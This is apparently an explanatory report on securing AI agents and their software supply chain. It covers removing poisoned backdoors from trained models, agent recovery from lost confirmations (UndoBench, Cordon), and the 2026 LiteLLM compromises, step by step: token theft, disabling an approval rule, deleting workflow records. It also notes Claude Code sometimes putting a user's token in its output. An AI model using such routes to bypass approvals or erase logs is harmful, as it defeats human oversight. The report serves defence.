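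To remove the backdoor, the company would have to use its training manifest to find the last version not trained on the false corrections, delete those corrections from the dataset and repeat the later training. It would also have to replace any compressed copies of the backdoored versions. More training on clean data is a poor substitute, because the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived every later stage. If the poison is in the base model, the company can't retrain it and would have to switch to another or wait for the publisher to fix it.

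### When a confirmation gets lost

An agent can also cause harm while recovering from an ordinary fault. Suppose the bank makes a payment but the connection drops before the assistant receives confirmation. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations with two small Llama models on 12 business workflows. Without this fault, the agents completed 83.5% of their runs. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying caused a duplicate action in 53.3% of trials.

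An idempotency key, a label attached to a request, lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeat. Most services in the test didn't check these keys. In a further test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the researchers made every service check them, and correct recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. The invoice company could base each key on the supplier and invoice number, so that two genuine bills for the same amount have different keys.

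The best response depends on when the fault occurs. These are the recovery rates on four workflows where the researchers could interrupt the action at three points:

| Method | Before the change | During it | After it, with confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key, where supported | 77.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Check the result, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

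Checking first helped most when the action had already finished. It helped less when a change was only half finished, because the agent sometimes couldn't see what had changed or had no way to repair it.

### Delaying actions until the task is complete

Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, groups an agent's actions into a transaction. The agent edits temporary copies of files, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon tracks which results influenced each action and checks the whole task before saving the files and releasing the outbox. If the check fails, it discards the changes and sends nothing.

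Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 test workflows. The researchers had built these workflows around the kinds of multi-step risk Cordon was designed to catch, so other attacks may be harder for it to stop. They also compared it with their own adaptations of existing defences. In 15 rollback trials, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. A Git reset left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the agent could never continue correctly. With an added command to delete untracked files, the agent could continue correctly in 12 of 15 trials.

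The average time for the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when reviewers approved every request. On two ordinary benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

The invoice company could hold a whole batch of payments in an outbox, so that a problem with the last invoice would stop the batch before any supplier was paid. Once the bank had made a payment, Cordon could only record it and help the company seek a refund. Cordon also can't hold actions by tools that bypass it.

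## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Recovery is especially hard when the malicious code is in a package the harness itself depends on. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI models. Both attacks depended on credentials that their owners had meant to replace but hadn't.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM, an open-source program from a company of the same name, lets developers call more than 100 models from different providers through one interface. They can include it in an application or run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from many applications to the providers. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month and that the gateway stores API keys for every AI provider an organisation uses.

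Suppose the invoice company uses one provider's model to read bills and another's to plan payments. A gateway can hold both providers' keys, so each application needs only a gateway credential instead of its own copy of each key, and the company can replace a key in one place. But anyone who takes over the gateway gets both keys. ITPro describes two flaws that made this possible. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take control of the gateway. The other let users redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and capture the keys. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9.

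A malicious release inside an application can read whatever that application can. In the invoice assistant's harness, it could steal the bank credential or bypass the external policy without sending the model a hostile email.

### March: a security scanner steals a publishing token

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its software, used a vulnerability scanner called Trivy. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had been replacing its credentials in stages after an earlier intrusion, but some of the old access still worked, so the attackers could get back in. Staged replacement is risky because an intruder with one working credential may be able to use it to read the new ones.

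On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed this version and ran it with access to the pipeline's secrets. These included tokens for publishing to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

On 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined both about 40 minutes later. The attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack and expose 70 private code repositories, according to Boost Security's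 *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

The quick discovery was partly luck. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that a bug in the malware made one user's computer run out of memory, and the user traced the problem to LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed.

LiteLLM's official container images, which package the program with everything it needs, were safe. LiteLLM built them from a list of exact package versions, so they didn't pick up the new releases. Giskard (2026), a company whose services use LiteLLM, avoided them for the same reason. Other people received a malicious release without choosing to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists several tools, including the agent framework CrewAI, that could install LiteLLM as a component without specifying a version.

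In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files. It linked 118,829 of the records, all taken from build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organisations in a separate dataset, but stressed that exposure doesn't prove a breach. Hudson Rock's co-founder attributed the thefts to the 40 minutes when the releases were available. SOCRadar disagrees, citing an August analysis that found the exposure had begun earlier. If that analysis is right, some of the data may have come from the malicious scanner instead of from LiteLLM.

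### A rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM paused releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its pipeline. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the new pipeline ran security scans in isolated environments, used separate repositories for testing and publishing, and adopted trusted publishing, which removes the need for a stored PyPI token. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release.

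This pipeline would have made it much harder for a scanner to steal a publishing token. But in October an attacker took over the accounts that controlled the pipeline.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give LiteLLM's final account:

1. **27 May.** Someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed its keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key.
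2. **10 October.** An attacker used the key to enter the system and copied a GitHub token. The agents used this token to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control over every repository.
3. **Over the following days.** The attacker added code to internal repositories that made their automated jobs reveal stored secrets. This produced tokens for two more engineers.
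4. **Before the release.** The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule.
5. **21 October.** The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

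According to LiteLLM's initial report, as described in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the attacker also used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records. This left investigators with fewer logs.

| Malicious release | Available (UTC) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| March, PyPI | From 10:39 | About 40 minutes |
| October, PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
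| October, container images | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

The container images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The security firm Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That isn't a count of victims, since one organisation may download a package many times and some downloads may never run.

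Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems. The attacker checked which AI models the accounts could use, probably to run them at the victims' expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the accounts' users and access keys. A company that waited until the next morning to replace its credentials would have been too late to prevent this. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

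Ankura (2026) reported that nobody had established a link between the October attack and TeamPCP. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to that group.

### How the explanation changed

On 21 October LiteLLM gave a different explanation. It had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal copy of its gateway that was reachable from the internet. It believed the attacker had entered through a recently patched flaw and found the GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs. LiteLLM had seen Claude Code sometimes include a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logged the response would save the token.

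Two days later Jensen and Wang traced the attack to the master key instead. They said the owner's token came from the agent system and the other two from automated jobs. LiteLLM left its first report online with a warning that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete.

LiteLLM assumed that the attacker had every credential and replaced them all, including those with no known connection to the attack. If it had acted only on its first explanation, by patching the gateway and cleaning its logs, the master key would still have worked.

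### The controls in each attack

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Protected the official images, but the pipeline installed Trivy automatically | Protected users who stayed on an earlier version |
| Trusted publishing | Absent | Present, but accepted the malicious release |
| Build provenance | The attackers bypassed the normal build | The record named the wrong repository |
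| Independent approval | The direct upload avoided it | LiteLLM had relaxed it, and the attacker held enough accounts to pass |
| Short-lived credentials | The pipeline held a reusable publishing token | Used for publishing, but not for the master key |
| Secret-free logs | No known role | The first explanation blamed logs, but the final one didn't |
| Egress control | Absent or too loose on computers that lost data | The same |

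The judgements that follow about what would have helped are inferences from how the attacks unfolded.

### Pinning and waiting

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a package to install. It works best with a hash, because an attacker may be able to point an existing version label to malicious code. Snyk reports that the Trivy attackers did this with a tool that runs the scanner on GitHub. LiteLLM had made its numbered image labels permanent after March, but labels such as "latest" have to move with each release. In October, "latest" and "main-stable" both delivered the malicious image.

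A company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting works only if somebody else examines or installs the release first, and it can delay an urgent fix. A company that stayed on 1.82.6, the last release before the March attack, would have avoided the malware but probably kept the two gateway flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.9. The invoice company could wait by default and let a reviewer approve urgent fixes sooner.

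### Trusted publishing and the missing hyphen

With trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI which automated workflow may publish its packages. The workflow proves its identity at each release and receives a short-lived credential. This would probably have stopped the March upload, because the pipeline would have had no reusable token to steal. But the scanner would have had to run separately from the publishing job, because inside that job it might have requested a credential itself.

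In October the attacker used the approved workflow, so PyPI accepted the package. Trusted publishing confirms which workflow published a package, but not whether it used the right source code.

The container image's build record did contain a warning. It gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm". IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for version 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware. A user could therefore have applied this rule:

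```
accept the image only if
    the signature is valid
    and the source repository is exactly "BerriAI/litellm"
    and the source code matches the official version
```

The malicious image would have passed the first condition, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it, but failed the second. The check has to be automatic, since a person could easily miss one hyphen. The check would have caught this attack, but an attacker with the same access could have used the owner's token to put the malware in the genuine repository. It would then have passed all three conditions, though other people could have noticed it more easily.

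LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and has signed new releases without a stored key since 15 November. Neither change would have stopped the October attacker, who didn't need to steal the signing key because the pipeline signed whatever it built.

### Three accounts and one attacker

Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and an account tied to a device in the office approves it. That week LiteLLM had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve releases, to publish bug fixes more often. The attacker had tokens for three engineers, and the system couldn't detect that one person was using them all.

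Keeping the office device in the process would have forced the attacker to take another step. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove this requirement too, although this would have left clearer signs in the audit log. The approval rule therefore failed Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that it be tamper-proof. A stronger design would keep the final approval in a separate system that GitHub owners can't change, and require a second person to approve any change to the rule.

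The token also bypassed GitHub's usual requirement that people confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes. GitHub doesn't apply this requirement to command-line tokens, which it issues after the user has passed two-factor authentication.

### Removing a key from view

The master key still worked 136 days after LiteLLM published it. If it had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working on 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Revoking it in May would have been better, because someone could have copied it within minutes of publication. After revoking a key, staff should try to use it to confirm that it no longer works.

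Shortening only the GitHub token's lifetime would have helped less, because the attacker could probably have returned for each new token as long as the master key worked. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage more. The agents needed only to propose code changes, so LiteLLM could have given them a separate account with permission to do that in a few repositories and no permission to change security settings.

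Users of the malicious releases had the same problem with revocation. Installing a clean version of LiteLLM removed the bad package but left the stolen keys working, so they had to replace every credential that the affected computer could reach.

### Secrets in logs

Cleaning the logs probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because Jensen and Wang trace the three GitHub tokens to sources other than the logs. But the danger LiteLLM first described is still real. In a separate incident on 18 March, LiteLLM found that one of its logging features could save API keys in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

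Detailed logs are especially risky at a gateway because it handles requests from many applications. A filter that removes credentials only from the usual login fields would miss a token inside a model's answer, where LiteLLM had seen Claude Code put one.

### Blocking unfamiliar destinations

In both attacks, the malware sent stolen data to internet addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own but didn't belong to the company. Allowing build machines to connect only to approved sites would probably have blocked these transfers.

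Egress control could also have stopped the scanner from sending LiteLLM's publishing token to the attackers at the start of the March attack. But build machines usually need to reach GitHub, where an attacker could use an account to receive the token. The machine running the scanner therefore should not have had a publishing token.
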